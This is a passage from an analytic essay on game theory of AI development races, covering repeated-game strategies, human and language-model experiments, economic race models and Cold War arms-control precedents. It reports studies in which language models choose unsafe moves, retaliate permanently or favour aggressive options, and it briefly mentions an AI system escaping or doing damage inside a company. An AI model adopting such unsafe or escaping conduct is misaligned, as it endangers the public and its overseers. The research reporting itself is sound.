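The result also depended on the payoffs and on who entered. A more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th.

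The scoring matters for AI because a company or state that wants above all to be ahead tries to beat its rivals rather than maximize its own total points. Unlike Axelrod's programs, AI developers also don't see each other's moves perfectly.

### What a misread incident does

Suppose developers A and B both play tit-for-tat and both deploy safely. Then criminals find a new way past A's filter and use A's model to break into a hospital's network. The filter was on the whole time, but B concludes that A has quietly switched it off. The table shows what happens next under three rules, with A's move first in each cell.

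| Rule both follow | Round 1 (B misreads A) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | safe, safe | safe, unsafe | unsafe, unsafe | unsafe, unsafe | unsafe, unsafe |
| **Tit-for-tat** | safe, safe | safe, unsafe | unsafe, safe | safe, unsafe | unsafe, safe |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | safe, safe | safe, unsafe | unsafe, unsafe | safe, safe | safe, safe |

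Under tit-for-tat, B drops the filter from its next release. A sees this as unprovoked and drops its own filter in the following release, but B has restored its filter by then because A's last release was clearly safe. They keep alternating, each believing the other started it, and earn an average of 2.5 a round.

The alternation lasts until someone misreads another move. That misreading is equally likely to make both safe or both unsafe, and from either position another misreading restarts the alternation. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time with both safe, half alternating and a quarter with both unsafe. Their average payoff is (3 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 a round instead of 3, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

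Better monitoring makes errors rarer, which delays the first feud but leaves the long-run average at 2.25. If each developer misreads one move in 100, the first feud starts after about 50 rounds. If each misreads one in 1,000, it starts after about 500. In a short race, that delay may be all the developers need.

The figure also depends on the assumption that people mistake unsafe moves for safe ones as often as they mistake safe moves for unsafe ones. Rivals who expect the worst of each other probably make the second mistake more often. If they make only that mistake, two tit-for-tat players can't return to safe play once both are unsafe, and their average sinks toward 1. With grim trigger, a single mistake is enough to produce that result.

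The alternating phase is worse for the public than its score suggests. The companies earn 2.5 out of a possible 3, but one of them makes an unsafe release in every round. If a round is a six-month release cycle, just four rounds last two years. Some moves also can't be undone. A company can restore a filter on a model it runs itself, but not on one whose weights it has published.

### Forgiveness and contrition

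Either developer could end the feud by releasing a safe model when its turn came to release an unsafe one. Charles Osgood's GRIT plan for arms control relies on unprompted moves of this kind. Generous tit-for-tat includes them by forgiving an unsafe move with a fixed probability, *q*.

The payoffs limit how often a player can forgive cheating without encouraging it. If the rival forgives with probability *q*, a very patient developer that cheats once gains 2 immediately, then has a 1 − *q* chance of losing 3 to retaliation when it returns to safety. Cheating once brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most 1/3. A developer that always cheats gets 5 when the rival forgives and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4*q*. That average stays at or below 3 if *q* is at most 1/2. To make both kinds of cheating unprofitable, *q* must therefore be at most 1/3.

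With that much forgiveness, a misread move leads to two retaliatory moves on average before one side forgives. If each developer misreads one move in 100, the pair averages about 2.98 points per round. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found the same rate of forgiveness in 1992 when they simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Strict tit-for-tat replaced the uncooperative strategies, and was then replaced by the generous version.

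A less patient rival calls for less forgiveness. If δ is 0.8, the limit on forgiveness falls to 1/6. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests AI models against 13 fixed strategies, including a generous tit-for-tat that forgives only 10% of defections. Two players this strict would retaliate nine times between them, on average, before one forgave and ended the feud. Forgiveness also has to be unpredictable, because if a company announced that it would overlook every third lapse, its rival would save its lapses for those occasions.

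In contrite tit-for-tat, a player that has defected by mistake accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, and then both players return to cooperation. This would suit a company that released a model with a broken filter, admitted it and did not treat its rival's response as a new provocation. It does not help A and B, because A has made no mistake to be sorry for and B believes its own response was justified. They fall into the same alternation as before.

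A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Two such players recover quickly from a misreading, as the table shows. B's unsafe move earns 5, so B stays unsafe, and A earns 0, so A becomes unsafe too. Both then earn 1 and switch back to safe moves. Nowak and Sigmund argued in 1993 that this strategy outperforms tit-for-tat in evolving populations.

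The strategy is a poor deterrent with these payoffs, however. An opponent that cheats once gains 2 and loses 2 a round later, so it comes out ahead if it values the present even slightly more than the future. An opponent that always cheats alternates between earning 5 and 1, which averages the same 3 per round it would have earned by cooperating. And a player using the strategy never stops exploiting a rival that always stays safe, because each round of exploitation counts as a win.

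Grim trigger deters the least patient rivals, but a single error ends cooperation for good. The rules that recover well from errors deter only patient rivals. When developers can't see much of each other's work, I expect errors to be the bigger worry, which favors generosity and seriously trying to find out what happened before responding.

### People in a simulated AI race

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, each participant played a company racing another company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and position. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

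The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, while each round paid only 0.6 to 2.4 points. An Unsafe move gained an extra half step, so a single one could decide the race. Afterwards the winner, but not the loser, risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90%, depending on the group.

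The researchers recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Their two main predictions, registered before they collected data, were that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's appetite for gambling, measured beforehand, would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both of these risk levels, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

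Copying an opponent's Unsafe move was the clearest of the patterns they found afterward. Its coefficient was about 0.6 in log-odds, or an odds ratio of about 1.8. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent played Safe would have about a 65% chance after the opponent played Unsafe. In earlier experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, many people also played something like tit-for-tat.

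The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker, although the paper's title refers to this effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what people did in the first round. If anything, players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

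Even the copying result depends on the method of analysis. The researchers had also registered an analysis that allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout. It gives a coefficient of 0.28, an odds ratio of 1.3, which narrowly misses significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the association as cause and effect. They recommend reducing competitive pressure, but everyone in the experiment had a rival and the same prize to win, so the data can't show how people would have behaved under less pressure.

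### Which strategies win the race

To make sense of the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe ignore the opponent. Conditionally Safe is tit-for-tat. Conditionally Antisocial Safe begins with an Unsafe move, then copies the opponent. In the model, players tend to imitate those who earn more, so successful strategies spread.

A single round of this race is what game theorists call Deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma, because two Unsafe players earn 2 each and two Safe players earn only 1 each. Restraint is worthwhile only because of the setback risk at the end, and only when the maximum risk is above about 13%. The table gives average earnings per player over a whole race. The predicted rates of Unsafe play come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed the model and put language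 models through the same race.

| Maximum risk | Both Always Safe | Both Always Unsafe | Winning strategy | Unsafe moves, model | Unsafe moves, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | Always Unsafe | 99% | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 98% | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | Conditionally Safe | 2% | 56% |

At 60%, players would earn more than twice as much if they all played Safe, yet nearly every move in the model is Unsafe. Players using the winning strategy open with an Unsafe move and then copy each other. They would answer a Safe move with a Safe move, but when two of them meet, neither ever makes one. At 90%, the winning strategy also copies but opens with a Safe move, and Unsafe play almost disappears.

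The Always Safe strategy does not win at any level of risk. A rival that makes one Unsafe move at the start and plays Safe from then on stays half a step ahead, with little chance of a setback, and takes the whole prize. This is a problem for unilateral restraint in a winner-take-all race.

Tit-for-tat succeeds at 90% risk because it loses to an Unsafe opponent. It plays one Safe move and then copies the opponent, so it stays half a step behind until the end. The opponent wins and faces the draw that will probably wipe out its earnings, while tit-for-tat keeps its small payments. Losing is safer only because the risk in this experiment is private. A company that deliberately stayed behind would not be protected from an AI disaster that harmed everyone.

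The model's predictions also swing between extremes, while people were moderately unsafe in all three groups. To bring the model close to the data, the researchers had to give success very little influence over which strategies spread and let players switch strategies at random more often. The model helps explain why opening moves matter, but it does not describe the participants well.

### Language models in the same race

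People increasingly hand decisions to AI models, and companies may come to use them for advice about their rivals. Older models differed in how they played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person, but GPT-4 defected permanently after the other player defected once, even if that player later cooperated. This strategy is called grim trigger, and under it a single misunderstanding can end cooperation permanently.

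Pham and colleagues had seven more recent models play the AI race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time. The three Gemini models chose it most often, between 73% and 83% of the time.

People's play varied more than Claude Opus 5's, which the averages don't show. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, human participants appeared in all eleven, while every race that Claude Opus 5 played fell into one of two. If every company in an industry took advice from the same model, the industry might therefore behave far more uniformly than one run by people.

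The models also differed in what they responded to. Pham and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each player's next move and measured how much it relied on each fact. The opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, and only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on its position in the race.

Claude Opus 5 also appeared to reciprocate, with 43%, but only because it and the copy it was playing responded to the level of risk in the same way. Both chose Unsafe in nearly every low-risk race and Safe in nearly every high-risk one, so their moves matched. Real companies can be misread in the same way. Two developers that weaken their testing in the same year may be copying each other, or both may be short of money.

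Instructions had a much larger effect than any of this. Telling a model that it represented an executive with a high tolerance for risk, instead of a very low one, raised its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured appetite for risk made almost no difference. Whoever writes the prompt can change how a model behaves in the race, so that behavior reveals little about any settled attitude to safety.

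How well the models understood the game is also uncertain. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out how a round would change the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also shifted with details that should not matter, such as which letter stood for the Safe move. Stronger models may well understand the game better, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that they do.

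### Safety games with a single round

Cobben and colleagues tested a wider range of situations with their benchmark, GT-HarmBench, which has 1,535 scenarios based on AI risks. Each scenario is a single decision. In one, the AI model advises a defense minister who must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Because there is no second round, the benchmark can test opening moves but not reciprocity. In the race model, opening moves made the difference between almost total safety and almost none.

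Fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, chose the action that was best for both sides combined in 61% of cases. They did so in 77% of chicken scenarios, 57% of stag hunts and 47% of prisoner's dilemmas. The low figure for stag hunts is more worrying than the one for prisoner's dilemmas, because in a stag hunt a player that expects cooperation has no selfish reason to defect. Individual models differed widely, with Claude 4.5 Opus cooperating in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

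Much of this cooperation depended on the story. When Cobben and colleagues removed it and showed the models only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models defected about 91% of the time. Even adding numbers to the story made them less cooperative on average. So someone who gives a model a table of payoffs and asks for strategic advice may get a more aggressive answer than someone who describes the same choice in words.

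The researchers also tried changing the rules, and the most effective change was a trusted mediator that privately recommended a move to each side, which raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts added only 3 points overall and made outcomes worse in chicken. In that game, both sides chose the disastrous option in 6% of cases without any intervention, 26% when they could exchange messages and 38% when they could sign contracts. The models often pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way. A developer that promises to stay safe whatever happens could likewise encourage a rival to press ahead, which is a reason to make the promise conditional.

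## Races in which a disaster would hit everyone

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who lost the race avoided the setback. In most economic models of AI races, however, a disaster ruins every competitor, including those who are behind, so each has a selfish reason to care how safely the others work.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best performance is certain to win, and its safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its AI works without a disaster. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) restates the case of two teams that know each other's ability. If a team would lose 90% of the prize when its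 rival won, a leader ahead by 0.45 in ability chooses a safety level of 0.5. A leader ahead by only 0.09 chooses 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams and more hostility between them can make the race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose only once, so no team can hold back for as long as the others do, or respond to a rival that doesn't hold back.

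### A race against a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms picks a development speed between zero and one at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold marks how much capability the world can handle, given the state of safety research and of the institutions that oversee AI. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*. If *g* is one half, safety work can keep up with a firm that develops at half speed.

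Neither firm is in danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits. The hazard generally grows with the more capable firm's distance above the threshold. If a firm pauses above the threshold, the danger lasts until safety work catches up.

A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing in the model, so the only reason to slow down is the risk of disaster.

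A firm races if it develops at full speed and paces if it develops no faster than safety work can keep up with. Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold. Their profits grow at a rate of *g*(α − β) if both pace and α − β if both race, a difference of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A constant hazard lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so racing together is more profitable than pacing together only if the hazard is below this difference.

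If the rival will race whatever the firm does, a firm that slows down gives up growth at a rate of (1 − *g*)α, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

These two figures are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result. The hazard usually rises as the firms move away from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as under the rising one.

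| Effective hazard | Cutoffs in the worked example | Stable outcomes for firms that start level at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both race |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both race, or both pace |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Both pace |

The middle range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so expectations about the rival matter over a wider range of dangers when each firm's progress hurts the other's profits more.

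### A leader facing a committed racer

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half and the discount rate is 3. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between the cutoffs. The unit of time is arbitrary, but if it is ten years, the firms discount future profits at 30% a year and the hazard is about 9% a year. If the two firms are level, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, to each firm per unit of its current profit, and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345, so both would rather pace.

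Now suppose one firm has a small lead. It is at the threshold with a capability of 0.2, while its rival has a capability of 0.1 and races. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then there is no danger, and the leader's profits stay level because its own progress raises them exactly as much as the rival's progress lowers them. The value of the slowdown depends on what the rival does after catching up.

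If the leader slows down and the rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader has to race too, having given up its lead for a short period of safety. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so the leader races from the start. If the rival instead begins to pace once it is level, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370.

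The possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain. With these numbers, the leader does better by slowing down if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to reciprocate. A leader that expects no reciprocation will race, even though both firms would prefer that they both pace, like a hunter in the stag hunt who expects to be alone.

Faster safety work, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favor pacing. For example, if the hazard is constant and *g* rises from one half to three quarters, both cutoffs fall by half, and only pacing remains at a hazard of 0.9. But pacing has to start in time, because a leader already far above the threshold would lose growth for a long time while the danger continued, and may do better to race forever.

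Fudenberg and Koh leave out several things that would matter to a real company. In their model, progress is certain, there are only two firms, and neither can speed up safety work by spending more on it. The firms differ only in how far they have progressed, so a careless company and a careful one are equally dangerous at the same capability.

### When a threat to race is credible

A firm could try to keep its rival from speeding up by threatening to race forever if it does, which is grim trigger again. As in chicken, the rival has no reason to believe the threat if carrying it out would hurt the firm that made it.

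Below the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, racing is the best response to a rival that always races, so the threat to race forever is credible. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds this cutoff, the threat can keep two level firms pacing whenever both prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Above the cutoff, a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while even against a committed racer. The threat is then no longer credible, but the firms don't need it, because fear of the disaster is enough to hold them back. Below the lower cutoff, the threat is credible but useless, since both firms would rather race anyway.

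So the threat works only in the middle range. Even there, a rival may not be deterred by a threat to race forever if it expects to negotiate a return to a safe pace, because both firms would still earn more by returning soon after the race begins.

### Hidden models

All this assumes that each firm immediately sees how fast the other is developing. In practice, companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly races has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* by the time its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are at top speed.

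The lag that firms can tolerate depends on how dangerous racing is. Pacing can't be sustained at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can be sustained at every lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing can be sustained only up to a maximum lag. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts that maximum at about 0.61 units of time, or six years if a unit is ten years. At a hazard of 0.6, just above the lower cutoff, the maximum is about ten and a half months. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the danger is only just great enough to make pacing worthwhile.

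A firm can gain by letting outsiders report on its internal progress, since this removes part of its rival's reason to race. But in this version of the model, only deployed systems can cause a disaster. If a system could escape or do damage while inside the company, a long lag would also hide the danger.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Fudenberg and Koh show when restraint is possible, but not how much one company would achieve by holding back alone, which Gan estimates using the model of competing laboratories. In the model, three equal labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for research on making its models more capable. Safety work gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

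When all three labs race, they put 50% into research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that serves their joint interests would cut research to 0.06%, extend the time to finish to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

If only one lab adopts the 0.06% share, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls by 18 percentage points to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Most of this fall comes from the one lab's own withdrawal. Had its rivals stayed at 50%, Gan's formula for combining the labs' dangers would have given a risk of about 61%, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points. If one lab takes the milder step of cutting its research to 10%, its rivals slow only to 46% and the risk falls to 68%.

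The rivals hold back so little mainly because they are competing for a commercial prize. A racing lab will accept a month's delay only if it lowers the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points, whereas under the common rule a reduction of 0.25 points is enough. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 0.25 is ordinary impatience.

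Whether rivals respond to restraint by slowing down or speeding up depends on the size of the prize. When one of three labs that start out level slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than three times what each lab would have without winning. With four labs, it must be more than eight times that amount. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly three times that amount, so rivals would not respond to a very small slowdown.

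Extra safety work also leads the labs to race harder. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs increase research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The risk falls to 54%, while the same safety share under a common rule would reduce it to 4%.

These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the size of the prize and the safety share, then set the advantage of finishing early so that racing labs would choose 50% research, so the model can't be used to predict how fast labs would race. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 points rather than 69. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of only 5% to 10%. The model's labs also pick one research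 share for the whole period, so they cannot copy a rival after seeing what it does.

### What a leading country's pause achieves

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same account of takeoff to two countries and gets a far more encouraging result for unilateral restraint. It puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader stops capability research for 12 months, and 27% if both do. The follower's cooperation therefore seems to add almost nothing.

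The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. This is because 81% of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these ideas left to learn as the gap closes. The table shows how the result changes with what the leader does and how long the follower's program remains dangerous.

| Policy | Risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Risk if each country's danger lasts until it finishes |
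|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety work | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader limits research to 2.5% throughout | 57% | 83% |
| Leader slows down to stay under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months and do safety work | 7% | 79% |

Gan's 29% estimate depends heavily on safety work. During the pause, the leader moves all its research computing power into safety, which raises the safety share from 5% to 55%. By Gan's formula, safety knowledge then grows about 2.2 times as fast as usual, and a year of this work removes almost 90% of the danger at every later level of capability, compared with about 64% for an ordinary year. If the leader pauses but gives the computing power to customers instead, the risk is still 71%, and the follower overtakes the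 leader.

This explains much of the difference from the three labs, whose safety share stays at 5% however much they slow down. If the leading country also keeps its safety share at 5%, the best constant research share that preserves its lead is 2.5%, and the risk is 57%. This matches the figure for one restrained lab exactly only by coincidence, but it suggests that slowing down without doing more safety work is about equally disappointing in both models.

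The leading country's program also causes most of the danger in the race, contributing 67 of the 80 percentage points, while the follower's contributes 13. The three labs, by contrast, each account for a third of the total hazard, so two thirds would remain if one lab withdrew and the others carried on as before.

But the follower's share is small only because Gan assumes that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect the world. If the follower's program stays dangerous until it finishes too, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Gan's assumption affects the result more than any other in the table, and there is little evidence for it.

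A leader also needs a long lead to pause for a year. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The pace of takeoff also matters. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months rather than 18, the leader's best pause lowers the risk from 87% to 49%.

The similar results for one-sided and joint pauses of 12 months are misleading, because the main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. The leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for more than 12 months. Again assuming the danger ends when the first country finishes, a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%.

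The fall from 80% to 29% is also not evidence that one developer's restraint encourages restraint in others, because the follower's program runs on a fixed path and cannot become more careful in response to the leader's pause. In the three-lab model, where rivals could respond, their response made little difference.

### Restraint that backfires

Holding back at the wrong time can be worse than not holding back at all. Under a monthly risk ceiling, the leader slows down just enough to keep its risk below a fixed level each month. This would lower the leader's risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if it had no rival, but with the follower racing, it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%.

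The ceiling has this effect because it slows the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most capable. The follower then nearly catches up at a high level of capability, but with much less safety knowledge, and its contribution to the risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. A pause at the beginning avoids this problem because the leader builds safety knowledge before either country reaches the most dangerous stage.

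Gan also considers whether a country would really resume development if it caught the other cheating on a joint pause. Early in the pause, a race would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting, and its threat to restart isn't credible. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, Gan's countries need a threat even when the danger is very high, because a country that advances alone takes strategic control and so has a strong reason to cheat. Gan invented the national values behind this result and states that no evidence guides the most important ones.

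### More competitors

Splitting an industry among more firms makes the race more dangerous in most of these models. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI's arrival is a catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed.

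In Gan's model, the risk of disaster grows with the number of racing labs, even though each new lab brings its own computing power. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% risk. Three labs put in 50% and face a 75% risk. Four labs put in 95%, the upper limit, and face an 81% risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, yet they still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources makes the outcome safer below the critical number of firms but worse above it.

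*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race with a large prize for the winner and little for anyone else. The model has a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off. A higher risk of catastrophe makes this region larger, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's work greater danger favors restraint.

The models seem to reach opposite results because they differ in what a firm gains by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader lowers the danger by slowing down and keeps earning profits even if its rival catches up. In a winner-take-all race, a firm that holds back loses the prize and may still suffer a disaster the winner causes. Which model fits AI better depends on whether second place is worth having. Several AI companies now earn large revenues, which counts against a pure winner-take-all model,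 but they may expect the last stage of the race to be different.

UChicago Harris also says that if one company credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. This is less certain given Gan's results, in which rivals may slow down only slightly or even speed up.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* found that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues traced this result to the paper's assumption that the best performer always wins. In their own model of two states, luck also affects who wins, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a performance lead improves a state's chances. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

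Learning a rival's true ability can then have two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to overtake the leader. States that discover they are close in ability cut corners on safety. This second effect is stronger when the race is very decisive, so openness then adds to the danger. Openness makes the race safer when luck plays a larger part. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate, the change comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

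They cite the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of the harm secrecy can do. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They use the launch of Sputnik in 1957 to illustrate the opposite effect, because it showed the Americans that the race was close and led them to speed up. Cases chosen to illustrate a model are weak evidence for it, but these show that both effects are plausible.

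Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology is dangerous as well as the winner's. Each state then gets less protection from its own caution, so it invests less in safety. Suppose neither state knows its own ability, a rival's victory would harm a state by 90% of the prize's value, and both programs contribute equally to the danger. By their formula, each state invests 45% less in safety than when only the winner's program is dangerous, unless the danger was low enough for the states to have chosen full safety.

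Their states choose a level of safety once and cannot revise it, so information can influence that choice but cannot help them respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, which is why openness about internal models helps them pace. A company deciding how much to disclose should therefore ask whether its rivals could still change course after learning what it discloses. If they could, disclosure makes conditional restraint easier. If each side is about to make its final push, news that the race is close may only make both less careful.

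Sharing research has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. If all the labs in Gan's model published their capability findings immediately, none could gain a lead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. They would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of this calculation.

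## Unilateral steps and replies in arms control

Advanced AI is so new that there is little direct evidence of whether one developer's restraint leads others to hold back. Nuclear and biological weapons have a longer history, and between 1958 and 1991 American and Soviet leaders several times gave something up first and waited to see what the other side would do. These are some of the best-documented attempts by rivals to hold back without first agreeing on a treaty. The comparison with AI is loose, because a government can count missile silos more easily than a company can inspect its rival's testing.

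### How GRIT works

In October 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, the psychologist Charles Osgood told a student peace group at Harvard that the arms race offered some hope. He argued that each side copied the other's hostile moves so promptly that it might copy friendly ones too (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit*, 1961). Earlier that year, for example, Moscow had freed the crew of an American RB-47 spy plane, and President Kennedy had then repeated that U-2 spy flights were over.

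Osgood's plan was Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes its rules from a book Osgood published in 1962. A country that wants to calm a dangerous rivalry publicly announces that it has adopted a policy of reducing tension, and it names a first step, such as withdrawing some bombers from the rival's border by June 1. It withdraws them by that date whatever the rival says. It invites a reply but doesn't demand a particular one. Bunn (2023) explains in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that a hostile government is likely to think any specific demand asks too much.

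A unilateral step has to be large enough for the rival to notice but small enough that the country stays safe if the rival doesn't reciprocate. The country keeps its ability to retaliate throughout. If the rival does nothing, the country takes more small steps in different places and fields, because the rival could suspect that a single concession is a trick. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival does something warlike, such as seizing a ship, the country responds firmly enough to show that it hasn't become weak, but mildly enough that the exchange can resume.

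Some large steps are easy to reverse. In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that the United States temporarily set aside half its nuclear forces by sending half its submarines to the Antarctic, putting half its bombers in storage and piling 20 meters of earth on half of its Minuteman missile silos. The change would become permanent if the Soviet Union followed within six weeks. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke 1987) cites the proposal in its notes. Garwin attached more of a demand than Osgood recommended, since he specified both the reply and the deadline.

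A rival could also return several small favors and then exploit a big one. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood cites this objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, who points out that nothing in GRIT ensures a rival will stay trustworthy as the stakes rise. Osgood may have seen the problem, because a revised list of conditions from 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first.

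### Why tit-for-tat is not enough

Two tit-for-tat players that are already hostile stay hostile, and GRIT is a way out of that position.

In the repeated game between AI developers, two developers that are both unsafe earn 1 point each per round. Suppose one of them makes a safe move, which earns it 0, and its rival plays tit-for-tat. The rival will make a safe move in the next round. But if the first developer has gone back to copying its rival's last move, it will make an unsafe move in that same round, and the two will keep alternating, with only one of them safe in each round. To prevent this, the first developer has to stay safe for at least two rounds in a row, which is why Osgood's rule about persisting is important.

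If the rival reciprocates, the first developer loses 1 point in the first round and then earns 3 points instead of 1 in every later round. If the rival never reciprocates, the developer loses 1 point in each of the two rounds before it gives up. When patience, δ, is 0.8, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of reciprocation is above about 20%. GRIT reduces the possible loss by starting with a partial concession, although the rival may find a small step easier to ignore.

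### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

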